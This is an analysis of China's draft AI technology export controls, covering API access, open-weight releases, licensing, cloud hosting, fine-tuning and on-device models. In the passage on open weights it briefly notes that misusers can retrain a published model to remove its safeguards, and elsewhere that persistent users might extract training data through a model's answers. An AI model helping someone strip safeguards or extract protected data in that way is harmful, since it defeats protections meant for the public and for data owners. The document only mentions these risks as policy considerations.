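The ministries depart from the principle for solar power. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement extends the solar entries to key and core equipment that carries a listed technology. A furnace or coating machine for advanced solar cells has much of the process built into it, so a foreign company that buys the complete line can make the cells without being taught the theory. The spokesperson said the draft names only a few such machines, and only where they carry technology above the thresholds. Other solar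 equipment is in principle outside the controls.

The AI entries have no equipment clause, so a Chinese company could sell the bank an empty server as an ordinary product. If it loaded the Hangzhou model onto the server first, it would also be exporting the model. A loaded server is the closest thing in AI to the solar furnace, because the buyer can start producing at once with technology it did not develop.

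A finished chip also embodies its design, but owning one does not enable the buyer to make more. If the ministries had copied the solar rule into the AI section, they might have needed to decide whether a chip "carries" its design, and Chinese chip companies could have had to apply for licences for ordinary sales.

### Does the exemption cover prohibited models?

The spokesperson's exemption covers restricted large models. The answer does not mention prohibited ones, such as models trained on core data. A company that misjudged the rule for prohibited models could not correct the mistake by applying for a licence.

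The power company from the previous section has trained a small model on grid records that count as core data, so it cannot send the weights to a grid operator in Laos. Could it instead keep the model in China and let the operator send its own fault reports through an API?

There is a good legal argument that a company could offer foreign customers access to a prohibited model from a server in China. The regulations define technology export the same way for every class of technology. If answering a foreign customer's questions from that server does not transfer a restricted model, it does not transfer a prohibited one either, so the export ban would not apply.

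The spokesperson's wording points the other way, as does the answer on biomedicine. The word "restricted" appears in both the test and the exemption. In biomedicine, the draft would prohibit the export of certain process platforms for cell and gene therapy, but the spokesperson said Chinese companies could use these platforms to provide outsourced research and production services to foreign clients. So the ministry was willing to exempt services that depend on a prohibited technology, and it said so plainly for biomedicine but not for AI.

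API access also carries a practical risk, because a model can repeat parts of its training data in its answers, and a persistent foreign user might extract core data that way. The argument from the definition is probably stronger under export law. But a power company would be reckless to rely on it without asking the ministry, and it would have to comply with China's data laws in any case.

The wording leaves less room to offer agents abroad without permission, because the exemption covers "large-model technology export" and high-performance agents have their own entries. A restricted agent that runs entirely on servers in China should pass the ministry's test for the same reason a model does. But many agents need a program on the customer's computer to open files and click buttons. If that program does some of the planning, part of the restricted technology may have gone abroad with it.

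### How firm is the exemption?

The main text of Announcement No. 48 does not exempt API access, apps, websites, SaaS or on-device deployment. It does include the exclusion for technology that is already public, the concession for biomedical licensing and the clause on solar equipment. 荣 cites the announcement for the public technology exclusion, but cites "official information" from the commerce ministry for the exemption of APIs and the rest. AsiaOne and 玉渊谭天 also trace the access exemption to the ministry's statements, and none of the three cites Annex 1 for it. The annex contains policy notes as well as the list of technologies, so a company's lawyers should look there first for a formal version of the exemption.

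The spokesperson's answer matters because the same ministry will help decide which exports need a licence, and officials would be embarrassed to penalise a company for doing what their spokesperson had said was allowed. But the answer is not a regulation, and the ministry could change its position by publishing another Q&A. The science ministry, which is jointly responsible for the Catalogue, did not issue this one.

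The Q&A and the announcement also differ on biomedical licensing. The announcement offers automatic licences and similar concessions for licensing that leaves ownership in China, while the spokesperson said in the Q&A that licensing the cell and gene therapy platforms abroad would be outside the controls altogether. The difference may only reflect how briefly the announcement summarises the annex, but a company planning a large investment would want to know which version the ministries will adopt.

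The lack of a formal clause matters less than it seems for API access and SaaS from servers in China. The regulations apply only when technology moves abroad, and in these cases the model stays in China. The spokesperson was interpreting an existing definition, so a lawyer could reach the same conclusion without the Q&A, although the regulations' reference to "technical services" leaves some room for argument.

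On-device deployment lacks that support. The weights cross the border and stay with the customer, so where the small model is itself restricted, the exemption depends only on the ministry's decision to allow it. If the final Catalogue contains nothing about on-device models, a developer could cite only the spokesperson's answer.

The spokesperson was answering reporters' questions about the period after the revised Catalogue takes effect. For now, companies must register before they license a listed technology for use abroad. A contract to install a model on foreign phones normally includes such a licence, while a contract for API access usually gives the customer only the right to use a service. A cautious developer might therefore register an on-device deal now, even if it expects to need no permission later.

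According to 玉渊谭天, people who took part in discussions on the draft are now most concerned about whether clearer operating guidance will follow. Useful guidance for on-device models would specify a maximum size and whether the exemption covers models trained on important data.

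## What happens to models whose weights are published?

When a developer puts its weights on a public website, anyone can download the model without signing a contract. Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models this way. The draft controls would not apply to technology that is already public. Publishing a restricted model for the first time would count as an export and need a licence, but the ministry says it will grant that licence automatically.

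According to 财新网's summary, the draft does not cover models that companies have already open-sourced, and future releases can get automatic licences. The first rule is better supported because it appears in the main text of 商务部's announcement. The second comes from the spokesperson's Q&A and is not in that text, although the policy notes in Annex 1 could include it.

The Q&A is fairly definite about open-source releases. In the 央视新闻 version, the spokesperson said that automatic licences and similar measures "apply" to these releases but only "may" apply to a company's own overseas cloud. The spokesperson also said exporters could "basically" go ahead as soon as they file, which leaves room for exceptions.

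### What counts as public?

The announcement excludes technology that has entered the "public domain" through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. In copyright law, nobody owns a work in the public domain, and almost no open-weight model would meet that standard. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use but leaves the copyright with DeepSeek. 荣 still considers the model fully public because anyone can get the complete weights from Hugging Face, an American-run site for sharing models. The ministries almost certainly use "public domain" in this sense too, since otherwise their reference to open source would have very little effect.

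Some open-weight licences carry restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. Anyone can still download the weights, so the technology has left China whatever the licence permits. Public availability therefore seems a better test than the licence terms, but the announcement does not specify which applies.

It is unclear which rule covers publishing a new academic paper. The announcement mentions papers only when excluding technology that is already public. If an engineer in Hangzhou wants to publish a new method for keeping a cluster of 20,000 cards running, the method will be outside the controls once the paper is out, but the exclusion doesn't clearly cover publishing it. The spokesperson's list of exports that qualify for automatic licences includes open-source releases, Chinese-run computing centres abroad, chip manufacturing overseas, joint research using foreign resources, and work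 on international standards. The list doesn't name papers, but it is open-ended, so papers might also qualify.

Alternatively, publishing a paper may not be a technology export at all, since a paper anyone can read for free is hardly a transfer through trade, investment or cooperation.

A developer could make the same argument about giving away weights, since it has no customer and receives no payment. But the regulations also list handing over technical secrets as a form of transfer, and weights are a technical secret until the developer posts them. The spokesperson assumed that an open-source release is an export. Most developers will probably accept that, because filing for an automatic licence should be much easier than arguing with the ministry.

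### One model, before and after release

Suppose the developer in Hangzhou decides to publish its 2.1-trillion-parameter model after the new Catalogue takes effect. The dates below are invented, and the two-day wait is a guess at what "basically" immediate would mean.

| Date | Event | Permission to send these weights to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| January | The developer finishes the model and runs it only in Hangzhou | Ordinary licence |
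| 1 March | It files for an automatic licence to publish the weights | Ordinary licence, because they are not public yet |
| 3 March | It uploads the weights to Hugging Face | None, once the upload is complete |
| June | The bank asks for help installing the model | None for the weights |
| September | The developer finishes an improved version and keeps it closed | Ordinary licence for the new weights |

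The upload on 3 March counts as the export, and the automatic licence covers it. After that, the developer could send the bank the same weights on a disk or copy them to its own servers in Singapore without seeking further permission.

财新网's summary refers to models open-sourced in the past, which could suggest that the exclusion covers only releases made before the new Catalogue takes effect. The announcement uses the word "already" and gives no cut-off date. A cut-off would also achieve little, because the developer would need a licence to deliver the March model to the bank, but the bank could download the same files for free from the internet.

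The ministries could order the developer to take down the page, but they could not undo the release, since thousands of people might have copies by then. If the developer had supplied the weights only to the bank, it could at least demand them back under the contract.

A developer could not use this route for a model trained on core data, because prohibited technology cannot get a licence of any kind.

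It is less clear how the controls would apply to models trained on important data. Taken literally, the spokesperson's answer would give their developers an automatic licence to publish them, even though anyone could then try to extract the data. The ministries would presumably want to examine such a model before its release, but then the licence would no longer be automatic.

### What stays controlled after a release?

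Developers who publish a model's weights usually keep the training data private. If a developer wanted to send that data abroad, China's data laws would matter more than the draft, which lists technologies, not datasets. But even after the weights are published, the developer's methods for choosing and cleaning the data could be part of the model's restricted "core technology".

The same goes for training methods. Developers often publish a technical report with the weights, and whatever the report explains is public. An engineer visiting the bank in June could discuss the report freely but might need a licence to explain anything it leaves out. That restriction would be very hard to enforce in an ordinary conversation between engineers.

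The improved version from September is a new set of unpublished weights, so it is restricted even if it differs only slightly from the public one. For customised models, the need for a licence seems to depend on where the retraining happens. If the developer retrains the public model in Hangzhou on Malaysian loan records, the result still has 2.1 trillion parameters and is unpublished, so the developer would seem to need a licence to send it to the bank. If the bank downloads the public weights and does the same retraining in Kuala Lumpur, no technology leaves China and nobody needs a licence.

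The developer might also be able to send only the changes. One common way to retrain a model leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction for each of the large tables of numbers that make up the model:

new table = original table + (tall, thin table × short, wide table)

If the original table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. The two smaller tables might measure 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, a total of 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of the original. At that ratio, the correction for the whole Hangzhou model would have about 6.7 billion numbers. The bank could add them to the public weights and get the full customised model.

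The correction is far below the 2-trillion-parameter threshold and does nothing on its own. The authorities could still call it core technology, especially if it contained a valuable new ability. But once a developer has published its main model, the part it keeps secret may be small, and a rule based on parameter count is poorly suited to controlling it.

### Why is it easier to give the weights to everyone?

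Under the draft, a developer would need an ordinary licence to give a model's weights to a single bank, but could get an automatic licence to publish them to everyone, including that bank, its competitors and foreign armies. If the ministries refused the licence for the bank, the developer could still publish the model, and the bank could download it.

This would be a strange way to keep a capability away from dangerous users. But the loophole is less attractive than it looks, because a developer that publishes the weights gives away what the bank was going to pay for and lets its rivals have it too. The loophole would mostly suit a company that already planned to publish the model.

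The spokesperson's main reason for the easier treatment of published models was to support an open-source ecosystem for AI innovation, which partly explains why private sales are treated differently. Other Chinese developers can study and build on a published model, so slowing releases would hurt them too, but they gain nothing from a private sale to a Malaysian bank. Publication also gives Chinese and foreign companies the same files at the same time, while an exclusive sale could give a foreign company something its Chinese competitors lack. That is a good reason to treat publication and private sales differently if the worry is commercial competition, but a much weaker one if the worry is military use.

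玉渊谭天 also argues that open weights help with safety. Training a top model can take tens of thousands of specialised cards, but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights allow more research institutes and governments to look for security problems and reproduce them. This is a real advantage over a closed model that only the developer can inspect. But people who want to misuse the model get the same access, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

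The spokesperson also said that China supports Global South countries in building their AI capacity. It would give further help to technology exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. That promise is separate from the rule on open-source releases, though freely available weights serve the same goal.

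How much an open model helps a poorer country depends on the model's size. A government office in Laos can download the Hangzhou model for free but would need expensive hardware to run it. It would probably be better off with a small model, which is unlikely to be restricted, or with an API. The largest open models are more useful to poorer countries when a local or regional cloud company runs them for many customers. Those customers would not depend on a developer in China that could cut them off.

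China's Supreme People's Court has also offered open-source developers some protection. On 7 September 2026, about five weeks before the draft, it published an opinion on disputes involving AI. The Chinese lawyer 游云庭 (2026) quotes its main condition in *最高院出台新规*: if a developer provides some of the code modules for AI software free of charge and publicly explains what they do and their security risks, a court may find the developer not liable when someone else uses the modules to infringe a third party's rights.

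Many developers may not yet meet that condition. 游云庭 checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B and found general disclaimers but no description of the models' functions or risks. The passage also refers to code modules, and weights may not count as code. Still, the opinion suggests that official support for open source extends beyond the commerce ministry and comes with a demand for more disclosure.

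### Could the state use the licence to stop a release?

One objection to an automatic licence is that officials would still have to issue it. At present, a developer has an interim duty to register but can otherwise decide for itself when to publish a model. Once the new Catalogue takes effect, publishing a restricted model without a licence would be illegal. Officials would know about each release before the public did, and they might refuse a licence even after years of approving every application.

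玉渊谭天 openly wants regulators to have this kind of power over technology transfers in general, and says the system will let them identify and cut off transfers that could endanger national security. The article's examples are illegal transfers and leaks disguised as business cooperation, and it does not suggest blocking open-source releases. But the ministries could use the same licensing system to block those releases if they changed their minds.

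Restrictions on published weights might start with the draft's cybersecurity entries. A very capable general model may be able to write the kind of constantly changing malicious code that the draft prohibits exporting. If the authorities decided that publishing the weights also exported that ability, the automatic licence would not be available. Applying this to every model that can write some malware would be extreme, since most good coding models can, but it would be easier to justify for a model that was much better at it than anything already public.

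The licence may add less power than it appears to, because the state already has plenty of influence over these companies. Before the draft, the ministry had reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. A company whose staff, offices and main customers are in China is unlikely to publish a model after officials have told it not to. The licence would mainly give officials reliable advance notice and a clear legal basis for punishing a company that published without asking.

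A written rule could help developers in some cases. A company under informal pressure to delay a release has no rule to appeal to. If the final Catalogue states that open-source releases receive automatic licences, the company can cite that text and ask why its own release is different. This protection would be much weaker if the promise appeared only in a spokesperson's answers.

### Have the releases continued?

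On 22 October, six days after the ministries published the draft, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, had registered without difficulty and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* calls this an "approval", but the original report describes a registration, meaning that the companies had told the ministry about their exports, as the interim rule requires.

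The 玉渊谭天 report suggests that the interim system can work quickly and that companies already treat an open-source release as something to register. Registering makes sense because the interim rule covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and an open licence grants that use to everyone. But 玉渊谭天 is close to the state and was writing to reassure readers that China was not closing itself off. It did not name the models or say how long the registrations took. The automatic licence does not exist yet, so the two registrations do not show how it would work.

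Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence that the draft has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft came out. A month later, the model was the leading open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

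According to 荣, the earlier Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so its successor may well be in the restricted class too, because of either its size or its ranking. If so, Moonshot had to register before publishing it. The report on DeepSeek and MiniMax came out almost two weeks before the successor's release, so it is not evidence either way about Moonshot.

Some analysts had expected tighter limits. Before the draft came out, the research firm Trivium China described Beijing as moving to restrict how widely Chinese open-source models could spread. Kendra Schaefer, its head of technology policy research, discussed how the ministry's reported talks with companies could change the way they release weights. The draft was milder, with an automatic licence instead of a ban. But Trivium China also saw officials weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks, and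 they may well judge that trade-off differently when the models are more powerful.

荣 is less worried about the draft's effect on open models, but the models named in the article are already public, which is weak evidence that their successors will be. The promised automatic licence and the usefulness of open models to Chinese companies are stronger reasons to expect further releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* notes that developers around the world have been turning to these models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. A company that stopped publishing could lose many of those users to a Chinese rival that continued.

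Chinese developers will probably keep publishing model weights, at least for models not far ahead of what is already public. Releases of the strongest models are less certain, and export controls are only one reason. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed before the draft appeared, and any developer with a model that customers will pay for has a motive to do the same. If developers publish the weights of fewer large models next year, it will be hard to tell whether the companies or the ministries made that choice. If a developer announced a date for publishing its weights, filed for the licence and then missed the date, that would be clearer evidence of the ministries' role.

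## What must companies file now, and how would licensing work?

A Chinese company that wants to export one of the 40 listed technologies must now register the export with the commerce ministry first. Once the revised Catalogue takes effect, the company would need a licence if the technology is restricted. The ministry promises an automatic licence in some cases, and the ordinary procedure would apply to the rest.

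| | Interim registration | Ordinary licence | Automatic licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status for the new AI entries | In force since 16 October 2026 | Proposed | Proposed |
| When the company files | Before the export | Before serious negotiations, and again after signing | Before the export |
| Time officials have | No limit given | 30 working days, then 15 | Almost none, according to the ministry |
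| Can officials refuse? | The announcement gives them no such power | Yes | Unclear |

### Registering an export

Under 商务部's announcement, exporters register on the ministry's online platform for technology trade. They must do so in four cases:

- They transfer ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property.
- They license technology in China for use abroad.
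- The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party.
- The commerce ministry requires registration in some other case, by a notice or similar means.

The licensing trigger probably covers most AI deals. If the developer in Hangzhou lets the bank in Kuala Lumpur install its model, it is licensing Chinese technology for use abroad and has to register before it sends the weights. (It is less clear whether this trigger also covers a customer who only uses the model through an API.)

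The change-of-control trigger goes further than the regulations' definition of technology export, which requires technology to leave China. Suppose a Singaporean fund buys 60% of the developer, while the weights and the engineers stay in Hangzhou. The developer should probably still register the deal, because a foreign party now controls the company that owns the model. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the BZW law firm, said the duty extends beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Han Kun had warned in April that officials might examine whether a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company was a disguised export of restricted technology.

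Han Kun's guide also warned about moving a whole research team abroad. This is not a listed trigger, but the company would still have to register if the move gave a foreign employer the right to use the team's algorithms. The ministry could also add such moves to the list by notice.

Companies must also register exports that they have begun but not finished. Suppose the developer signed a contract in August to send the bank a new version of the model every month for a year, and had sent two versions by mid-October. It had to register before sending the third. It is less clear whether a company must register if it delivered everything in September under a five-year licence, because the customer is still using the technology. The announcement does not define when an export is finished, so registering is the safer choice.

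The form covers basic information about the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. A company can list several technologies on one form if it is exporting them to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise it should generally file separate forms.

These questions suit a sale to a bank better than an open-source release, which has no named recipient or price. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have found a way to answer them, since *China won't stop its AI from going global* reports that both had completed registration by 22 October.

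Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the duty to register covers their technology, according to the ministry's answers in 央视新闻, though they can ask the two ministries for help. The draft's thresholds are only proposals for licensing, but developers already have to use them to decide whether to register. This is easy for a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, but the developer of a model with 1.5 trillion has to work out whether it is in the global top ten, and which ranking to use.

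### Can the ministry refuse a registration?

The main text of the announcement does not give the ministry the power to refuse an export. It also sets no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision, so as written, it requires companies to notify the ministry rather than seek its permission.

The 40 technologies include the 14 that the ministries want to ban, but for now the announcement requires only registration for these as well. The power company that trained a model on core data could in principle register the export today. China's data laws would probably block the export, and officials would almost certainly contact the company before it sent anything.

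The spokesperson said registration is meant to help officials learn how much demand there is to export these technologies, manage them better and guard against potential export risks. A simple record would be enough to measure demand, but the aim of guarding against risks suggests that officials intend to act on some of what companies tell them.

If a company registers an alarming export, the commerce ministry can probably ask the cabinet to approve a temporary ban without waiting for the new Catalogue. The spokesperson cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the basis for registration. Before the 2025 revision, the law's article on catalogues also let the ministry, with the cabinet's approval, temporarily restrict or ban the export of a technology that was not in any catalogue. Article 20 replaced that article and appears to keep this power.

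Interim registration is separate from the contract registration that China already requires for freely exportable technology. A company must complete interim registration before it exports the technology. Contract registration happens after the contract is signed, and the contract is valid even if the company never registers it. A company that exports a listed technology this winter may need both registrations.

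### The ordinary licence

The ordinary procedure is not new. Companies already use it for restricted technologies in the current Catalogue. The technology trade regulations require two rounds of approval, with the negotiations in between:

1. The company applies for permission. Han Kun's guide gives the provincial commerce authority as the place to do this.
2. Commerce and science officials review the application and have 30 working days to decide.
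3. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the company hold substantive negotiations with the foreign customer and sign a contract.
4. The company applies for the licence itself. It submits the letter, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical materials it will export and proof of the parties' legal status.
5. Officials check that the contract is genuine and decide within 15 working days. The contract takes effect when they issue the licence.

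The two reviews can take 45 working days, or nine weeks if there are no public holidays. If the Hangzhou developer applied on 1 March and spent two months negotiating with the bank, it might get its licence in early July.

Four months is a long time for an AI model, which the developer may have replaced by then, though it may be tolerable for a chemical process that a factory will use for twenty years. The developer also can't seriously discuss price and terms until officials have approved the export, but a bank comparing suppliers wants to discuss them at the start.

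Updates could also require new licences, because the regulations require one if the main content of a contract changes. The developer could write a year of monthly updates into the original contract and argue that a new version is not a change. If officials disagreed, monthly updates would be impractical, because each version could be out of date before its review ended.

Companies may find it hard to avoid the system, even though customs officers won't see weights sent over the internet. The spokesperson reminded solar exporters that they need the licence for foreign exchange, banking, tax and customs formalities, and the regulations apply the same rule to technology exports generally. When the bank pays the developer, the developer's own bank in China can ask for the licence.

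### The automatic licence

The regulations have no automatic licence for technology, so the ministries will have to create one. The nearest model is the automatic licence China uses for some freely traded goods, mainly to monitor the trade. The Foreign Trade Law has long required officials to grant it to anyone who applies before customs clearance. If the technology licence worked the same way, it would be little more than registration. But these technologies are restricted, so the ministries have a reason to keep some discretion.

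For AI, the spokesperson listed five kinds of export that would qualify:

- open-source releases
- exports to computing centres abroad that Chinese companies build and run themselves
- exports needed to have chips manufactured abroad
- joint research and development that uses foreign resources
- work on international standards

Chip manufacturing is on the list because many Chinese chip companies only design chips and pay a factory to make them. A foreign factory needs the design before it can start, and the draft would restrict many processor designs. Without an automatic licence, a Chinese company might have to wait months for permission to send its design to the factory.

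Standards work also involves disclosure. If engineers from Hangzhou want an international body to adopt their method for connecting chips in a large cluster, they have to explain it to the other members, some of whom work for competitors.

The joint research case, which China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes as "overseas joint R&D", is the easiest to interpret too broadly. A clear example would be a Chinese laboratory and a Singaporean university training a model together on the university's computers. But if the foreign partner contributes only money and leaves with the training methods, the arrangement is close to a sale. The spokesperson did not specify how much each side has to contribute.

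A company's own overseas cloud may also qualify (see the section on ways of offering a model abroad). The spokesperson added exports for public health emergencies and humanitarian relief in the answer on biomedicine. That answer refers to restricted technologies in general, so a company sending a restricted AI model to a disaster relief agency could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

An ordinary sale or licence to a foreign customer is not on the list, so the bank in Kuala Lumpur would have to wait for the full procedure.

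The ministry promises extra help for capacity building and similar work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it has not explained whether this means an automatic licence, a faster ordinary one or something else. Membership alone would probably not help the bank, since a commercial loan-checking system is hard to present as capacity building. A project to train government engineers in a member country would fit that description much better.

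### Penalties

The main penalties for exporting without permission come from the technology trade regulations and the Criminal Law. If a company exports a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, prosecutors can bring charges such as smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. In less serious cases, the commerce ministry can issue a warning, confiscate the illegal gains and fine the company one to five times that amount. It can also withdraw the company's permission to engage in foreign trade. For a company that exports more than its licence allows, the fine is one to three times the gains.

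Suppose the Hangzhou developer earned 20 million yuan by sending the bank a restricted model without a licence. It could lose the 20 million and also pay a fine of 20 to 100 million yuan.

A fine based on gains does little to deter an open-source release, since the developer may earn nothing directly from it. The Foreign Trade Law has fallback fines for violations that bring in little or no money, but a large AI company would probably worry more about prosecution or losing its right to trade.

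These penalties don't clearly cover the interim duty to register. The main text of the announcement sets no penalty for failing to register, and the penalties in the regulations are for exporting without a licence, which is different from failing to register. The ministry could argue that registration is a temporary restriction under the Foreign Trade Law and that ignoring it breaks that law. Even if that argument failed, skipping registration would be risky for a company that will soon need licences from the same ministry.

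### Where the draft stands in December 2026

The consultation closed on 15 November. As of early December, registration is still the only new duty in force. The ministries asked for comments on the scope, the thresholds, the control policies and the easier procedures. They did not commit to publishing the replies, so changes in the final text may be the best evidence of what companies requested.

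The announcement sets no date for the revised Catalogue. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on a person familiar with the discussions, that China could finalise it before 2027 and publish guidance on implementation afterwards. That would be much faster than the previous two revisions. The ministries consulted the main companies before publishing this draft, which may save time. But one unnamed person's view of what could happen is weak evidence, and a final text in 2027 still seems more likely.

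The announcement does not explain what happens to an export that a company has registered but not completed when the new Catalogue takes effect. If the developer is still sending the bank monthly versions then, it would presumably need a licence for the remaining ones, and getting one through the ordinary procedure could interrupt deliveries for months.

The sequence Reuters described would make this worse. If the Catalogue took effect on publication, as the 2025 revision did, and the guidance came later, a developer planning an open-source release that week would know it needed an automatic licence but might not know how to apply for one.

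## Which cases does the draft leave unclear?

Companies have to decide for themselves whether a deal is a technology export, and the published texts give them little help with several common kinds of deal. In *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES expects Chinese AI companies expanding overseas to face more clearly defined restrictions. The restrictions are clearer about technologies, most of which have numerical thresholds, than about deals. As 玉渊谭天 pointed out, the commerce ministry explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. For large models, the spokesperson described what would be controlled with little more than the phrase "overseas local deployment".

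The two Dacheng lawyers who joined the consultations, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told 玉渊谭天 that the draft took up many of the concerns companies had raised. Companies now want clearer operating guidance. The ministries have not ruled on any of the cases below, so the likely answers are inferences from the ministry's test (whether restricted technology moves out of China) and from the wording of the existing rules.

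### Renting servers from a foreign company

Researchers at major Chinese AI labs have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. EconoTimes attributes this to a Reuters report that cited a person briefed on the matter.

Many labs depend on such servers because they are short of advanced chips. American export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, but a Chinese lab could rent the same chips in another country. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters (2025) relayed but could not verify. Non-Chinese companies owned and ran these data centres. The technology site Tom's Hardware explained that American rules at the time allowed such leases only if a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware.

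China's draft instead favours computing that Chinese companies own. The spokesperson offered automatic licences for a company's own overseas cloud and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves. A lab that rented servers to comply with American rules falls outside the ministry's examples, while a lab that bought its own could lose access to the American chips.

If the Hangzhou developer copies its finished 2.1-trillion-parameter model to a rented data centre in Johor, Malaysia, it needs a licence because restricted weights leave China. Whether it can get an automatic one depends on whether the ministry counts rented servers as the developer's "own" cloud. The developer holds the passwords and can erase the weights, as it could on its own machines, but the landlord controls the building and could copy or seize the disks. The spokesperson's list of low-risk settings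 is open-ended, so the ministries could add rented servers that only the tenant can unlock, but the developer can't count on an automatic licence until they do.

Training a model from scratch in Johor is a stranger case, because there are no weights to export at the start. The developer sends its training code and data to Malaysia and creates the weights there. Serving foreign customers from Malaysia then wouldn't involve exporting weights from China, and copying the model to Hangzhou later would be an import. But the training code came from China and is probably part of the model's restricted "core technology", in which case the developer would still need a licence to export the code.

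The draft's concession for joint research that uses foreign resources fits this case poorly, because a company that only rents out machines is not really a research partner.

If the developer starts training in Hangzhou and finishes in Johor, it exports a partly trained model. The model may not be able to do much yet, but it already meets the size test because it has had 2.1 trillion parameters since training began.

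The issue may soon matter less for the best American chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The restrictions are aimed at Chinese use of overseas data centres, according to *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026). But Chinese developers will still want to rent foreign-owned servers close to their customers, with whatever chips they can get. The ministries could settle most of these cases by stating whether "own" means owning the machines or controlling the model on them.

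### Selling through a foreign cloud provider

Large cloud providers run marketplaces where customers choose among many developers' models and pay the provider for what they use. Suppose the bank in Kuala Lumpur already buys its computing from an American cloud company and finds the Hangzhou model in that company's catalogue. For the bank, using the model this way is ordinary API access. But if the cloud company runs the model in its own data centre, the company must have the weights.

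The developer supplies weights to the cloud company, which sells answers to the bank. The API exemption fits the sale to the bank but doesn't help the developer, because the weights have already left China. Han Kun's April guide, written before the draft, warned about deals of this kind, in which a foreign company receives weights trained in China and can use the technology.

The treatment should therefore depend on how the marketplace works behind the screen:

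| What the cloud company does | Where the weights are | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the model and forwards requests to Hangzhou | China | Outside the controls |
| Rents machines to the developer, which runs the model itself | Abroad, in the developer's account | Inside; automatic licence uncertain |
| Runs the model for its own customers | Abroad, in the cloud company's hands | Inside; ordinary licence |

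A bank might not be able to tell these arrangements apart, except that forwarding requests to Hangzhou would be slower and would send its loan files to China. Many customers use a foreign cloud to keep their data out of China, so forwarding, which needs no licence, is also the hardest arrangement to sell.

None of this affects models whose weights are already public. Amazon and Microsoft began hosting DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, and any cloud company can download a published model without a contract. Sharing weights before release could still be a problem. Cloud companies like to offer a new model on the day it is released, so they need the weights some days earlier for testing. The developer would seem to need an ordinary licence to send these unpublished copies, even if it already had an automatic licence to publish the same files the following week.

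Guidance could fix the timing problem by extending the automatic licence to copies sent shortly before a release. For closed models, the ministries would have to decide whether a large foreign cloud company with good security counts as a "relatively controllable" setting. An American company seems unlikely to qualify, because an American court or agency could order it to hand over the weights.

### Fine-tuning a model for a foreign customer

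Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples from a particular job. The bank might upload 20,000 past loan decisions so the developer can adjust the model to the bank's lending rules.

If the developer does this in Hangzhou and the bank uses the result through an API, the deal should be outside the controls because the bank never receives the weights, even though its data changed them. If the developer sends the altered weights to Kuala Lumpur, it exports a restricted model, just as it would by sending the original.

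The case is less clear if the contract makes the bank the owner of the altered weights, as customers often want, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under the ministry's test, nothing has moved. But transferring ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad triggers interim registration, with no stated condition about where the files are. The technology trade regulations also list assignment as a form of transfer. The developer should therefore probably register this contract now, and might need a licence for it later.

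A different contract could avoid the problem. The bank could own its loan data and have the exclusive right to use the altered model, while the developer kept ownership of the weights and promised to delete them when the contract ended. The bank would get nearly everything it wanted, but it could not take the model to another supplier.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's legal class. Suppose a German carmaker asks the developer of a 7-billion-parameter model, which anyone may export, to fine-tune it on records from the carmaker's vehicles in China. If the authorities class those records as important data, the fine-tuned model could become restricted despite its size, and the developer might need a licence to send it to Germany. A few days of fine-tuning could be enough, because the training data matters far more in this case than the amount of training.

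The guidance would need to cover whether a fine-tuned model inherits the class of the original and whether a foreign customer can own weights that it doesn't hold.

### How small is "lightweight"?

The 央视新闻 text exempts what translates literally as "local device-side lightweight deployment", which clearly covers phones. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly bulletin, reported in July that China's internet regulator had announced the filing of seven generative AI services that run on phones. It also reported that several of Samsung's flagship phones would carry MiniCPM, an on-device model from the Chinese company ModelBest. If Samsung sells those phones outside China, they would be a typical example of what the ministry seems to have in mind.

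Cars, factory robots and office workstations are less clear. They are all devices, but some can hold a much bigger model than a phone can, especially if the model is compressed. If the developer stored each of the Hangzhou model's 2.1 trillion parameters in an average of 1.6 bits, the weights would take up 420 gigabytes and fit on a workstation with 512 gigabytes of memory. The model would lose some accuracy and might run slowly, but the bank would have a working copy of the whole restricted model. It's hard to believe that the ministry would call this model lightweight, even though compression would have made it smaller.

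The ministries could set the limit in several ways. A list of device types would be easy to check, but computers keep gaining memory, and a company can build a powerful server in a desktop PC case. A limit relative to the original model's size would be too loose, because a tenth of a model with 2.1 trillion parameters is still 210 billion. A test of ability would address the concern most directly, but it would have the same problems as rankings.

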